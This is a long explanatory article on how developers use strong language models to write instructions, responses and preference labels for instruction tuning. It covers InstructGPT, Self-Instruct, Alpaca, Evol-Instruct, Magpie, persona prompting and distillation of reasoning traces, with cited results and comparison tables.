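# Using strong language models to write and label instruction-tuning data: quality, cost and risks

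## What instruction-tuning data is and why models now write much of it

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow requests. It starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and trains it further on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. Developers also call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For early assistants, people wrote most of the examples by hand. Since 2023, developers have increasingly used strong language models to write them, at first OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and now often open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation.

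Such material is usually called synthetic data, a broad term that covers different mixtures of human and model work. A dataset may pair real people's questions with a model's answers, or a model may write both the questions and the answers while a person judges which answer is better. The dataset's quality, cost and risks depend considerably on which parts a model made.

### From base model to assistant

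A base model continues text, which is a different task from answering a request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traced the failings of GPT-3, its 2020 base model, partly to this mismatch. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research there, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If asked to explain the Moon landing to a 6-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because a random webpage containing that line might do the same. InstructGPT, the instruction-tuned version, answered, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they sent the pictures back for everyone to see. That answer was the model's output, not part of its training set, but the request and answer together have exactly the form of an SFT example.

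The other kind of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same instruction and a label marking the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, reproduces the screen on which annotators ranked outputs. The outputs shown are short texts about parrot research, like those a model might write when asked to summarize a news article. The top-ranked text reports that parrots easily imitate human speech, and a lower-ranked one describes green-winged parrots telling apart two noises that differ only in their order. Those two texts and their ranking make one preference pair, which the annotator can produce without writing anything.

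In SFT, the model receives the instruction and then the response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the training procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to raise it. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of the response given the instruction. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy that distillation consumes, uses this standard loss, which in slightly simpler notation is:

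$$L(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y$ is the response, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, and $\theta$ denotes the student's parameters. Each term is the log-probability of one token given the instruction and the tokens before it. A token the student gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6, so the least likely tokens add the most. The sum covers only the response. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes masking out the user's side of each conversation, so that the model is trained to answer requests but not to write them.

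The formula does not depend on who wrote $y$. The energy study kept the original instructions in its datasets, replaced the responses with a teacher's, and trained with the same objective. The substitution requires no extra engineering, which partly explains how fast it spread.

Preference training then starts from the SFT model and uses preference pairs to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. One approach trains a reward model to predict the preference labels, then uses it to score new responses during reinforcement learning. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the SFT model directly on the pairs. Preference pairs add information about which plausible answers to avoid, which SFT data lacks, and annotators only need to judge responses rather than write them as they do for SFT.

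### Three jobs

An annotator, whether a person or a model, can write instructions, write responses, or label responses by ranking them, scoring them, or marking them right or wrong. The instructions determine what the student model practises, and the responses determine what it imitates. The labeller decides which answer counts as better when two look passable.

Real datasets mix human and model writing. One of the sources of *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, is WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Real users typed the instructions in WildChat and a chatbot wrote the responses, so neither "human" nor "synthetic" is an accurate label for it.

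### The human pipeline of InstructGPT

In 2022 people still did all three jobs. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test on spotting sensitive text, ranking outputs as the researchers did, and writing careful answers to delicate requests. To pass, they needed roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and an average score of 6 out of 7 for their written answers. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%.

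The contractors began by writing instructions, because customers of the plain GPT-3 seldom typed any. They made up arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and turned the uses that people had named on OpenAI's waiting list into concrete requests. Once an early InstructGPT was running, the larger source became customers' requests on OpenAI's Playground web page, where a notice warned that these might be used. The contractors also wrote responses, called demonstrations. For labelling, they ranked between four and nine responses to each instruction, all written by models, gave each a quality score from 1 to 7, and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts.

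| Use of the data | Instructions from labellers | Instructions from customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | a written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

These figures are for the training portions that Ouyang and colleagues report. The SFT figure overstates how much people wrote, because the team made several examples from one labeller's instruction by drawing different sets of worked examples for it. The demonstrations were also short. Half of those written for contractors' instructions ran to 18 tokens or fewer, roughly a sentence. The ranking figure understates the number of comparisons, since one ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs. Two contractors comparing the same outputs agreed 72.6% of the time.

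Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI said that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing and data used for pretraining, and described the process as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had.

### Why teams replaced the people

The idea of using a model as an annotator is older than InstructGPT. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 label training data for much smaller models on nine tasks, including sentiment analysis, sorting news by topic and summarising articles. Reaching the same performance cost 50% to 96% less with GPT-3's labels than with human labels, and the small models often outperformed GPT-3 itself. On a small budget, a mixture of GPT-3 and human labels was usually best, and one version that worked well had people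 relabel the examples GPT-3 was least confident about.

In the same experiments, however, GPT-3's labels were noisier than human labels, and purely human labels gave better results when the budget was large. The experiments simulated human annotation by using the labels already in the datasets and pricing them at a cloud provider's list rates. The tasks had short outputs, and most had right answers. On this evidence, I would not assume similar savings for open-ended conversation, though the general finding that model labels save money has held up.

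Developers of assistants later gave similar reasons and added some of their own. NVIDIA called collecting good human data "time-consuming and costly" and found the existing openly licensed datasets increasingly inadequate. The Tülu team listed lower price, the ability to request data for a particular skill, and the underlying models' broad knowledge. Meta wrote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it could generate programming data at lower cost and larger scale, "unconstrained by the expertise level of annotators".

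The advantage in scale is the easiest to verify. InstructGPT's SFT set held fewer than 13,000 examples, while Meta used models to generate more than 2.7 million for programming alone. Models also produce data faster because they are available at any hour, unlike InstructGPT's forty contractors.

Consistency is a limited reason to prefer model labellers. Human labellers who agree 73% of the time leave obvious room for improvement, and a model can apply one written rubric to a million items without tiring. But NVIDIA had to run each comparison through its LLM judge (a language model asked to compare responses) twice, with the order of the responses reversed, and kept only the pairs that got the same verdict both times. Meta scored its SFT data with both a reward model and a prompted Llama, and reported high disagreement between the two.

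The claim that a model often writes a better response than a hired writer is plausible for difficult programs and long proofs, since a generalist contractor probably knows too little to write them well and the InstructGPT demonstrations were short. The claim became harder to dispute once developers wanted responses with the reasoning written out. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later model family from the Allen Institute, allowed up to 32,000 tokens for a single response to a mathematics problem. Developers don't commission hundreds of thousands of responses that long from freelancers.

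### How far the replacement has gone

Nemotron-4 340B, from June 2024, is the clearest early case, because models wrote instructions, wrote responses and judged which responses were better. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Mistral, wrote instructions on about 3,000 topics, and NVIDIA added real requests from a public log of chats. Mixtral also wrote the first round of responses, and an intermediate version of Nemotron, already better than Mixtral, wrote the next. For the preference pairs, NVIDIA used known answers or checking programs to choose the better response where possible, and a model elsewhere. Over 98% of the data came from models. People contributed about 20,000 examples, half for SFT and half as preference judgements.

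Those 10,000 human judgements had more influence than their share of the data suggests. NVIDIA trained its reward model on them, then used that model to filter conversations and rank most of the responses in preference sets of 160,000 and 300,000 examples.

A month later, Meta divided the work differently. People still wrote many of the instructions and labelled preferences, but Llama wrote most of the responses used for SFT. Annotators held conversations with the models, compared two responses at each turn on a four-level preference scale, and sometimes edited the one they preferred. For each human instruction, the best current model generated between 10 and 30 candidate responses, and a reward model trained on the human preferences selected one.

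Tülu 3, from November 2024, used 939,344 instructions for supervised fine-tuning, drawn from real users, volunteers, paid experts, older research datasets and models. About 285,000 of them, or 30%, came from five datasets for which the team had a model write new mathematics, coding and formatting tasks. Several of the borrowed datasets were also made by models. The team kept existing responses written by a person or a leading model. GPT-4o wrote the rest, except for the Python solutions, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote. The preference labels were also model-generated.

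Olmo 3, a year later, used almost no human-written responses. The SFT set for its reasoning model has about 2.27 million examples. In every category that the report describes, a model wrote the responses, even to instructions from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. The model was usually QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1, both open-weight models from China. Many instructions are repeated with up to 16 different responses, so there are considerably fewer distinct instructions than examples. The formatting and new coding responses were filtered with checking programs and with test cases written by GPT-4.1. People's most visible remaining contribution is writing instructions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the data for Olmo 3's conversational model, lists 302,406 WildChat examples among 2.1 million for SFT, or about one in seven.

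| Report | Instructions | Responses for SFT | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | contractors and customers | contractors | contractors |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024 | models, some real users | models | checkers and models, from a human seed |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024 | annotators and models | mostly models | people for preferences, models for filtering |
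| *Tulu 3*, 2024 | people and models | mostly models, some people | models |
| *Olmo 3*, 2025 | people and models | models | checkers and model-written tests, for filtering |

Model-written responses are standard in the open reports of 2026, and interest has shifted to where they come from. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes adding successful solutions from the model's own early reinforcement-learning runs to the SFT data. *Motif 3* (2026) reports an SFT corpus built mainly from NVIDIA's published Nemotron datasets, supplemented with collected and synthetic data. A preliminary model also did some of the labelling, by locating the decisions where failed attempts at a task tended to go wrong. *It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, replacing both pretraining and instruction tuning with a single stage of training on SYNTH, an entirely synthetic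 corpus grown from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Its results are for small models, including one with 600 million parameters, so they are little guide to common practice.

The models used as teachers have also changed. Self-Instruct and Alpaca used early OpenAI models. GPT-4 then became the standard teacher of 2023, and Peng and colleagues published a dataset of its responses within weeks of the model's release. It is no longer the standard. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute used the part of WildChat that GPT-4 had answered, but for Olmo 3 it took WildChat instructions and generated new answers with DeepSeek R1. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B with two Qwen models from Alibaba as teachers. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) uses Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T and GLM-5.2, and the teacher that scored highest on the target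 test produced the weakest student. Kimi-K3 scored 27.0 and its student 19.7, while Qwen3.8-2.4T scored 23.9 and its student 22.8.

All of this comes from developers who publish. The closed laboratories disclose little about who writes or labels the data for their current models. OpenAI published a table of instructions by source in 2022 but has not published one for its present models. Developers who release a model's weights do not necessarily disclose its training data either. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of open-weight base models from four developers, included the OLMo and Apertus families specifically because their training data are known. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much human writing remains in the data for the most widely used assistants.

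## Getting the instructions: from people, from a model, or from both

Instructions were among the first data researchers tried to generate in bulk with models, although people still write many of them. A team can use requests that people have typed, ask a model to invent them, or have a model expand a small set written by people. Invented requests tend to be easy and similar to one another, and most of the methods that followed Self-Instruct try to fix at least one of these problems.

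### Self-Instruct

Most later methods copy the procedure in *Self-Instruct* (2023, first released in December 2022) or were designed in response to it. Wang, Kordi and colleagues used plain GPT-3 to write the data and then trained the same model on it, so the data did not come from a stronger model.

Their unit of data is a task, which consists of an instruction and one or more instances, each an input paired with its output. For example, GPT-3 wrote the instruction "Given an address and city, come up with the zip code", and the instance for it pairs 123 Main Street, San Francisco, with 94105. Other instructions, such as a request for a letter from a cat's perspective, need no input.

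The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks with one instance each, which formed the starting pool. A program then repeated four steps:

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and print them as a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The list breaks off at "Task 9:". GPT-3, being a base model, continues the list with up to seven new instructions.
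2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of answers. The prompt includes 31 seed instructions already sorted into the two kinds.
3. Have GPT-3 write instances. For most tasks it writes the input and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to match, because the usual order gave lopsided data. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences.
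4. Discard near-duplicates, instructions that mention images or graphs, and instances that give different outputs for the same input. The survivors join the pool, where step 1 can draw on them.

The near-duplicate test uses ROUGE-L, which measures how far two texts share the same words in the same order. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words and the two texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual form of the score is:

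$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

An instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. The score measures shared wording, so the filter can reject a new task or admit a rephrased duplicate. Suppose the zip code instruction, which has 11 words, is in the pool, and GPT-3 proposes "Given an address and city, come up with the time zone". That also has 11 words, and the first nine match, so it scores 18/22, or 0.82. The filter rejects it, although finding a time zone is a different task. "What is the postal code for this street address?" has nine words and shares only "the" and "code" in the same order. It scores 4/20, or 0.20, and gets in, although it describes the same task as the zip code instruction.

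The run produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that more than half of the instructions had a similarity score below 0.3 with their closest seed, so GPT-3 had done more than paraphrase its examples. Its outputs were much weaker than its instructions. One of the researchers checked 200 instructions, with one instance each, and found that 92% described a valid task but only 58% had an acceptable output.

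The student still improved greatly. On 119 research tasks it had not seen, it scored 39.9 for ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answers, against 6.8 for plain GPT-3 and 40.8 for an early InstructGPT model. Some of that gain came from learning when to stop, since plain GPT-3 usually kept generating irrelevant and repetitive text.

Wang and colleagues also used 252 new instructions to test how the amount and quality of the data affected the student's performance. A student trained on the seeds alone got the top grade for 31.0% of its responses, and one trained on the full dataset got it for 44.4%. Training on 16,000 instructions was enough to achieve nearly all of that gain. Keeping the instructions but having a later InstructGPT model rewrite the outputs raised the figure to 54.4%. For this dataset, improving the responses helped more than adding more instructions of the same kind.

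### What Alpaca changed

In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues) reused the 175 seeds but replaced GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions. This change turned Self-Instruct into a form of distillation. It also let the Stanford team state its requirements directly in the prompt instead of disguising the request as an unfinished list.

Stanford's notes on the code list the other changes. The team asked for 20 instructions in each call, so it paid for the fixed text of the prompt once per batch. It dropped the classification step and generated one instance per instruction instead of two or three. This produced 52,000 instructions with responses for less than $500 in API fees, or under a cent each. The original run had cost only about $600, so the total saving was modest, but Alpaca's responses came from a better model.

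Training LLaMA 7B, Meta's small base model, on this data cost less than $100. Five of the student authors then compared the resulting model, Alpaca, with its teacher model in a blind test on the Self-Instruct evaluation set, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The result persuaded many people that a few hundred dollars could buy a good assistant. However, the test was small, its judges had helped develop Alpaca, and it covered only single requests without follow-up questions. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that its scale and diversity might be limited.

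### Evol-Instruct and easy instructions

Both people and models write mostly easy requests. *WizardLM* (2023) found this pattern in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. It suggested that the cause was that few annotators are experts and difficult questions are tiring to write. The paper's remedy, Evol-Instruct, has a model rewrite existing instructions to make them harder.

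In each round, a program picks one of six operations at random for each instruction. Five make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, demanding more reasoning steps, or attaching complicated input such as structured data. For example, a request for a packing list might gain the condition that everything must fit in a small backpack. The sixth writes a new, rarer instruction in the same domain to widen coverage. For the harder rewrites, the prompt limits the change to "a bit harder" and 10 to 20 extra words, because a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the student generalise worse.

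ChatGPT rewrote each instruction, answered the new version, and judged whether the rewrite added anything to the original. If the answer had fewer than 80 words and contained "sorry", the program treated the instruction as having become too hard and put the old version back for another attempt. This rule limits the method because it discards many of the instructions that ChatGPT cannot answer. Four rounds produced about 250,000 instructions from Alpaca's 52,000 and took 624,000 API calls.

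To compare evolved instructions with human requests, the team trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 evolved instructions and tested it against Vicuna, the same base model trained on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. Ten annotators preferred the model trained on evolved instructions, with a win rate 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the team's own test set and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test set. The team had built its test set to include more hard questions than usual. On the hardest of these, annotators preferred the model to ChatGPT, its teacher, by 42.9% to 35.0%, but over the whole set they preferred ChatGPT by 40.8% to 28.0%.

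In the later paper *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did not find that Evol-Instruct had the same advantage over ShareGPT. They trained Llama-3-8B on each dataset and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares responses to 805 instructions taken from real use. After a correction for response length, the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo was 9.7% with ShareGPT and 8.5% with Evol-Instruct, a difference too small to show which is better. Evol-Instruct probably helps with difficult requests and makes little difference to ordinary ones.

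### Magpie and the need for seeds

Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct both need a starting set of instructions and a carefully worded prompt, and the new instructions often stay close to the old ones. Magpie needs no starting set or carefully worded prompt. It relies on the template in which a chat model receives conversations, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. Normally, software inserts the user's request after the first marker. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continued the text by writing a plausible user request and closing the turn. They then sent that request back with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the same model wrote a response. Sampling is random, so each repetition gives a new request.

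Magpie's success is slightly puzzling because developers usually mask the user's side of conversations in training. Xu and colleagues suspect that chat models memorise something about the range of instructions in their training data, but they did not test this. If they are right, Magpie recovers some information about a private dataset from a model whose developer published only the weights.

At cloud prices, generating three million examples with the 8-billion-parameter Llama cost $0.12 per thousand, and generating one million with the 70-billion-parameter version cost $1.10 per thousand. Writing the instructions accounted for very little of this cost. The smaller model spent 1.55 hours writing three million instructions and 50 hours answering them.

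In one comparison in the paper, the team used the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to generate data by both Self-Instruct and Magpie, then trained the corresponding base model on each dataset. The length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo was 7.2% with Self-Instruct data and 22.0% with Magpie data. The Magpie set was three times as large, but size is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because GenQA, a synthetic dataset of 6.5 million conversations, reached only 9.1%.

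Magpie's weakness is that a team gets whatever mixture of requests the model produces. More than half of the requests from the larger Llama asked for information, and few involved reasoning. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a student trained on 300,000 of these examples scored 47.9, against 71.7 for Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model. A system prompt, a note placed before the conversation, can steer the mixture by describing the model as, say, a mathematics assistant. Xu and colleagues used this to produce 150,000 extra examples in mathematics, code and reasoning, and adding them raised the score to 63.1. Magpie also requires direct control of the template, which in practice means using an open-weight model.

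### Personas and repetition

Personas help when a team wants many instructions of one kind. A model that receives the same request a thousand times tends to return variations on a few ideas, and including a different description of the person asking each time can make the results more varied. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) drew a billion such descriptions from web data. According to The Decoder, they inferred what kind of person might be connected with a web text, and also used existing personas to generate others who would have a relationship with them.

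The persona descriptions are short. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) gives the example of a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers. A model writing an arithmetic problem for that person might use follower counts instead of apples.

*Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), which compares persona collections, puts the public release at 200,000, much smaller than the headline figure. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* instead contains six million synthetic Americans whose ages, jobs and locations follow official statistics. This guards against one bias of personas drawn from the web, which over-represent people who are written about online. It does not make the resulting requests realistic, because they are still a model's guess at what, for example, a 60-year-old electrician would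 ask a chatbot.

### Real requests against invented ones

By 2025 Magpie was the leading public dataset, and it was unclear whether human-written instructions were still useful. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* by pairing human-written instructions with model-written responses.

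They took their instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations that people held with 25 different models on a public website. They removed conversations flagged as toxic, which left 732,392. They then kept only the user's first message from each and deleted duplicates, which left 453,889 instructions. Two open-weight teachers, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-IT, generated new responses to these instructions. They then trained four base models and scored them on MT-Bench, which has 80 conversations in eight categories and uses GPT-4 to rate responses from 1 to 10.

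| Student | Magpie | Human instructions, Llama responses | Human instructions, Gemma responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.40 | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.47 | 6.79 | 6.58 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.61 | 7.10 | 6.92 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 6.85 | 6.49 | 5.44 |

These scores do not isolate the effect of the instructions. The Magpie set has 300,000 examples, about 150,000 fewer than the others, and its teacher was the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which is weaker than the 405-billion-parameter version. Ma and colleagues therefore also compared the sets on Llama-3.1-8B with equal numbers of examples. With Llama-3.1-405B as the teacher for both sets and 49,052 examples, human instructions scored 6.20 and Magpie's scored 5.61. With Gemma as the teacher and 200,000 examples, human instructions scored 6.50 and Magpie's scored 5.82. Both gaps are much larger than the variation between repeated runs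 of the test, which was usually about 0.1. At 300,000 examples, where the teachers still differed, the gap was only 0.14.

The equal-size comparisons have a weakness of their own. Ma and colleagues cut their large dataset to 49,052 examples by having a model score every response and keeping the top ninth. The Magpie sets had gone through similar filtering, but not necessarily as strict. The choice of test may also favour Ma and colleagues' data, because the group that collected LMSYS-Chat-1M also created MT-Bench, and people who visit a website to compare chatbots may well type the kind of question that a chatbot benchmark contains. I still think the result is good evidence that real requests are useful, since it held with two different teachers, but the size of the advantage is less certain.

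OLMo-2-13B is the exception, scoring 6.49 with human instructions and Llama responses and 6.85 with Magpie. Human instructions were ahead on the first turn, by 7.50 to 7.16, but behind on the second, by 5.39 to 6.50. Ma and colleagues point out that this Magpie set contains multi-turn conversations, while theirs contains single exchanges. That is a reasonable explanation for OLMo, but the other three students did better on the second turn when trained on the single exchanges than when trained on Magpie. Something about OLMo made it more dependent on seeing follow-up questions in training. A team that starts from chat logs can avoid the problem by keeping the later turns.

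The same experiment also shows how much old responses can limit the value of good instructions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.15 when trained on the best of the responses already in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which date from mid-2023. Replacing them with new responses from Llama-3.1-405B raised the score to 6.82.

For Japanese, Ma and colleagues translated the instructions with DeepL and had both teachers answer in Japanese. Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.64 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench when trained on Gemma's responses, and 3.85 when trained on an earlier Japanese dataset built by Self-Instruct with GPT-4, though that dataset was about a ninth of the size. With Gemma as the teacher, four of the five students beat their developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Gemma was also clearly better than the much larger Llama teacher, the reverse of the English result.

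The student models had learned to follow Japanese instructions without learning much about Japan. Ma and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with Swallow, a version of it further pretrained on Japanese text. Instruction tuning was enough for writing, role-play and science questions, but the humanities category, which covers Japanese history, finance and manners, benefited from the extra pretraining. Translated English requests probably contain few questions about these topics, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have learned more from requests written by Japanese users.

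### A 2026 comparison that favours Magpie

A newer comparison appears to contradict Ma and colleagues. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 14 instruction datasets, using up to 230,000 examples of each, and averaged the results over 16 benchmarks. The model trained on Magpie scored 54.59. The one trained on WildChat, whose instructions come from real users, scored 51.66, barely above the base model's 50.73.

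However, the datasets used different teacher models. ChatGPT wrote WildChat's responses, while several models produced the Magpie set, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the responses. Magpie's largest lead over WildChat was in writing, at 42.59 to 32.37, where response quality should matter a lot. Ma and colleagues got their improvement by discarding old responses like WildChat's. Evol-Instruct is a better match for WildChat because ChatGPT also wrote its responses, and WildChat's real requests scored slightly higher, at 51.66 to 50.96. The two studies are compatible if Magpie's advantage in the second came from its teachers, but nobody has tested this by giving WildChat's instructions new responses in the same setup.

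Peng and colleagues built a dataset from human documents instead of human requests. They used a method called backtranslation, in which a model reads a web text on a subject such as law or history and writes an instruction that the text would answer well. The model adopts a persona and specifies the content and length. Some of the resulting instructions fit their document badly, so a model answers each one without seeing the document, and the pipeline keeps the instruction only if the answer covers the same points as the document. That check raised the average score from 51.26 to 55.22. Letting the teacher model consult the document while writing the final response raised the score to 57.84, the highest of any dataset in the comparison.

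This is weak evidence for personas in particular. LongForm, an older form of backtranslation without personas, scored 37.57 on the same documents, but the newer method added both personas and the detailed requirements, and the results do not separate their effects.

### Which source suits which project

Real requests are the best starting point for a general assistant, if the team can get them and has permission to use them. They need cleaning, which removed more than half of LMSYS-Chat-1M, and they need new responses if the existing ones come from an old model. Chat logs also contain little about products that have no users yet, and little in languages whose speakers were not using the service.

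Self-Instruct is still a sensible approach for a narrow task with no logs, such as an internal tool with its own input format. The team writes a few hundred varied seeds and has a strong model extend them. Adding personas is an easy way to vary the output if it becomes repetitive. Backtranslation has better evidence behind it for fields with plenty of good documents but few recorded questions, such as much of the humanities. Evol-Instruct makes sense once the student easily handles the team's existing instructions, provided the teacher can still answer the harder versions.

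Magpie suits a team that wants a large general dataset quickly and has no logs. The team needs to check the mix of requests against the intended use, and probably add mathematics and code. Writing the instructions took only about 3% of the computing time in the larger Magpie run, so a team can write far more than it needs, select the ones that fit, and generate responses only for those.

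## Having a teacher model write the responses, and filtering them

Better responses to the same instructions improved the students in both the Self-Instruct and the LMSYS-Chat-1M experiments. In spring 2023 GPT-4 was the obvious model to write these responses, but researchers soon disagreed about how much a student could learn from them.

### Alpaca's instructions, answered by GPT-4

In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft kept Alpaca's 52,000 instructions but replaced text-davinci-003's responses with GPT-4's. GPT-4 answered each instruction once, in at most 512 tokens. The team then trained LLaMA 7B on the new pairs with Alpaca's training schedule, so any difference between the resulting model and Alpaca should come from the responses.

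Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, compared the students on 252 instructions. On helpfulness, GPT-4's student got 54.12% of the votes and Alpaca got 19.74%. On honesty and harmlessness, the workers most often chose a tie, and Alpaca was slightly ahead of GPT-4's student. The better teacher apparently made the student more helpful but not more honest.

The same workers rated the 7-billion-parameter student about level with GPT-4 on all three criteria. Peng and colleagues also had GPT-4 score answers to 80 other questions, and on these the student beat a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca but scored below GPT-4. The gap between the student and GPT-4 is more convincing than the workers' near-tie, because one might expect GPT-4 to favour a model trained on its own outputs.

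Measuring word overlap with reference answers on 9,000 tasks produced yet another ranking, with Alpaca above both the student and GPT-4. Peng and colleagues suggest that the student and GPT-4 often gave the right short answer but surrounded it with conversational text.

### Imitating style without the knowledge

A month later, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley offered an explanation for such near-ties. They collected ChatGPT outputs that were already public: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 responses from a research corpus, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord servers. They then trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of this material.

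About 70 crowd workers compared the students' outputs with ChatGPT's on 255 instructions, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the best student's outputs as equal or better. But the ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added data. On MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and Natural Questions (factual questions about Wikipedia topics), the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

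The scores on Natural Questions also show when imitation did work:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT outputs | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers modelled on the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Narrow imitation therefore closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT, while broad imitation widened the gap.

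The students did pick up style from the broad data. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most data did so 81% of the time. This was close to ChatGPT's consistency with itself, since a second ChatGPT answer to the same request used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 classed 98% of the student's outputs as authoritative in tone, compared with 57% for plain LLaMA. In one example, the student answered a question about two reinforcement learning algorithms with the same overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, but every difference it claimed was wrong. A crowd worker without a background in the subject could easily miss that. The human comparison also left out programming, because crowd workers could not review it reliably.

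Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning, which uses perhaps a thousand times less data, mainly teaches it to present that knowledge. Training a student model to state facts it has not learned may even teach it to guess. The researchers recommended building better base models instead of collecting more imitation data.

The drop on Natural Questions probably overstates the damage, because the test counts only exact matches and chat data teaches models to give long answers. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Similarly, some of the gain from the narrow data may come from learning to answer in a few words. But these explanations don't easily account for the lack of any gain on three quite different tests.

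### What explanations and reasoning traces changed

The Berkeley student models had learned from ordinary chat responses, but in June 2023 another Microsoft project, Orca, trained its student on GPT-4's explanations of how it reached its answers. Training on a teacher's reasoning became much more important in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before answering, along with smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek trained the distilled models with SFT alone, without reinforcement learning, and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 51% of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students.

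In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) aimed to match those results with public data. Their final dataset has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science, each with a reasoning trace from a teacher model. In the table below, GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Student | Training examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
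|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | about 1 million | 60.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

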